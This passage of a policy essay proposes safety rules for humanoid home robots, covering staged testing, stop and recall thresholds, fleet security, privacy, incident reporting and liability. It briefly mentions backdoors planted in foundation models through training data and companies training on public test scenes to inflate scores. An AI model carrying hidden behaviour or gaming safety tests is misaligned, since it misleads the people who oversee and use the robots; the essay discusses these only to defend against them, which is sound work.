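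*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* also gives a sensible order for the tests. The company starts with analysis on paper and offline tests of the model, then moves to simulation, tests with the robot's real computers, supervised physical trials and finally a small pilot. It feeds failures from later stages back into the earlier tests. For a home robot, the pilot could start in employees' homes, then move to volunteers without children and then to families. The company would publish the condition for each step before reaching it. 1X already tests NEO in employees' homes, so it would mainly need to add the published conditions.

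Updates should also reach customers gradually, mainly to limit how many households are exposed to a rare fault at first. A week-long trial on five of the 500 robots would catch frequent failures but provide little evidence about rare ones. The five robots would collect 560 hours of operation, and even if none failed, that would rule out only failure rates above about one per 190 hours.

### When to stop or recall robots

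A framework could start with four rules for stopping robots:

1. After a death or permanent injury, the company suspends the activity involved on every robot with the same version until it has found the cause and an outside reviewer agrees.
2. After two dangerous failures within 100,000 hours, it withdraws the version.
3. If an intruder has controlled any robot, it closes remote control across the fleet until it has repaired the flaw.
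4. If someone has removed or weakened a safeguard without approval, it releases nothing new until it has restored the safeguard or revised the safety case.

The second rule is based on the same calculation as the required hours. If the true rate were one failure per million hours, a fleet would expect 0.1 failures in 100,000 hours, and the chance of two or more would be about 0.5%. Two failures in that time are therefore good evidence that the claimed rate is wrong. The 500 robots would reach 100,000 hours in only 12.5 days, so the rule can identify an unsafe version long before the company could have shown it to be safe. The company will occasionally withdraw a good version under this rule, which is acceptable when it can restore the previous one overnight.

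A robot may be supporting a person or holding a pan when the company orders it out of service, so it should first finish or reverse the movement, put down its load and reach a stable position. For less serious problems, the company can remove one ability, such as handling knives, or lower the robot's speed limit. The framework should also name who may end the suspension, and this should not be the person responsible for sales.

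Some faults need a physical recall. If a joint brake wears out early, no software update will repair it, and the company should tell owners to stop using the robot until someone replaces the part.

### Fleet security and private data

Security and safety overlap in a robot. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From bits to atoms*, point out that an attacker or an unlucky reflection could cause the same error in a distance sensor, and the robot may hit someone in either case. They trace how a fault can spread between a robot's layers, which range from its cloud update services to its motors. A company that assesses cybersecurity in one department and collisions in another can miss faults that spread this way.

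Five measures would limit what an intruder can do:

- Every robot has its own encryption keys, so that breaking into one does not open the rest, as it could with Unitree's G1.
- The robot installs an update only if it can verify that the maker approved it, and no employee can approve one alone.
- No account can command more than a fixed number of robots at once.
- Nobody can raise the limits on speed and force over the network.
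- The robot can reach a safe position without a connection, since an attacker may cut it.

The model also needs checking. Robot makers usually build on language and vision models that other companies trained on large amounts of internet data. Sinha and colleagues warn that someone may have planted hidden behaviour in such a model through its training data, which the robot maker often can't inspect. The supplier should therefore report what it has done to look for such behaviour, and the robot maker should keep the robot's physical limits outside the model's control.

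The simplest protection against surveillance is to collect less data. A home robot could process images on its own computer and then delete them, except for short recordings around an incident or material the household has agreed to share. A visible signal should show everyone in the room when someone is watching remotely. The company should publish how many employees can view recordings from homes and how often they do.

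Perlo and colleagues want robots to carry "black boxes" that keep the sensor data and, if possible, the model's reasoning from the minutes before an accident. They acknowledge that these recordings create a new target for data theft. A reasonable compromise is to overwrite the recording every few minutes unless the robot detects a fall, a hard contact or an emergency stop, and to encrypt whatever it keeps.

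### Incident reports, staff warnings and outside review

*Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) calls for standardised incident reporting, shared tests and certification. Reports should cover near misses as well as injuries, because near misses happen more often and a company learns from them before anyone gets hurt. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* points to existing AI incident databases that collect both.

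Each humanoid company could publish the same figures every quarter: falls, unwanted contacts above a stated force, failed stops, intrusions and remote interventions, each per 1,000 hours of operation and by type of setting. The company should report a severe incident to the regulator and the other owners of the same version within 72 hours, the deadline New York will use for frontier AI.

Qin and colleagues add that, after an incident, the records should let an investigator see who requested the action, what carried it out, which check approved it and whether anyone intervened. A company can test this by causing a harmless fault and asking someone outside the team to reconstruct what happened from the log.

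A company's figures are reliable only if its staff can report bad news. The allegations against Figure, which the company denies, show what a framework should prevent, even if a court finds them untrue. An engineer who believes the company has weakened a safeguard should not have to choose between silence and a lawsuit. Anthropic already lets staff report breaches of its safety policy anonymously. A robot company could go further and let employees, contractors and remote operators report directly to the outside reviewer. It could also promise in writing not to punish anyone for a report made in good faith. The company would record who approved each decision to remove a safeguard, and why.

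Perlo and colleagues recommend audits of both manufacturers and developers, and suggest a national laboratory or private testers could check the robots. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* says independent testing matters most when the developer chooses the test situations or decides what counts as a violation. The independent tester should keep some situations secret. Chang and colleagues have published their test scenes, which helps researchers, but a company could train its model on them and score well without making its robot much safer in a real kitchen.

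The reviewer also needs the power to delay a release, because a review that arrives after 10,000 robots have been sold is mostly useful in lawsuits. To keep the cost reasonable, a company whose robots stay behind barriers could have one review a year, while a company putting robots in homes would need one before crossing each threshold and before each major model update.

### Who is responsible for what

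Perlo and colleagues ask who should be at fault when new software runs on older hardware, or when a manufacturer fails to send out a safety update. A framework can answer part of this question before a case reaches court.

| Stage | Model supplier | Robot maker | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Tests the model in control of a robot and publishes its weaknesses | Tests the complete robot and signs the safety case | Checks that the workplace matches the safety case |
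| Updates | Announces changes in behaviour and keeps the old version available | Repeats the tests and decides whether to install the update | Installs security fixes and leaves the safety settings alone |
| Daily use | Looks for misuse of models it runs online | Monitors the fleet and orders stops | Supervises the robot and tells people nearby how it behaves |
| After an incident | Hands over the model's records | Leads the investigation and publishes the result | Reports the incident and preserves the robot |

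The robot maker should be mainly responsible by default, because it chooses the model and is the only one of the three that can test the whole machine. This is a heavy burden for a start-up that buys its model from Google or NVIDIA and can't inspect it. The contract should therefore require the supplier to share its test results, warn the maker of changes and help with investigations. The supplier should not be able to change the model in a working robot without the maker's consent, even to improve it.

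A family can follow simple instructions and report an accident, but it can't perform the operator's other duties in the table. In homes, the maker should be responsible for the supervision and checks, including any it delegates to remote operators, and include their cost in the robot's price.

A framework would need to divide responsibility differently for customers who write their own control software, as many of Unitree's do. If a university replaces the walking program, it becomes responsible for how the robot walks, while the maker remains responsible for the limits that the university cannot switch off.
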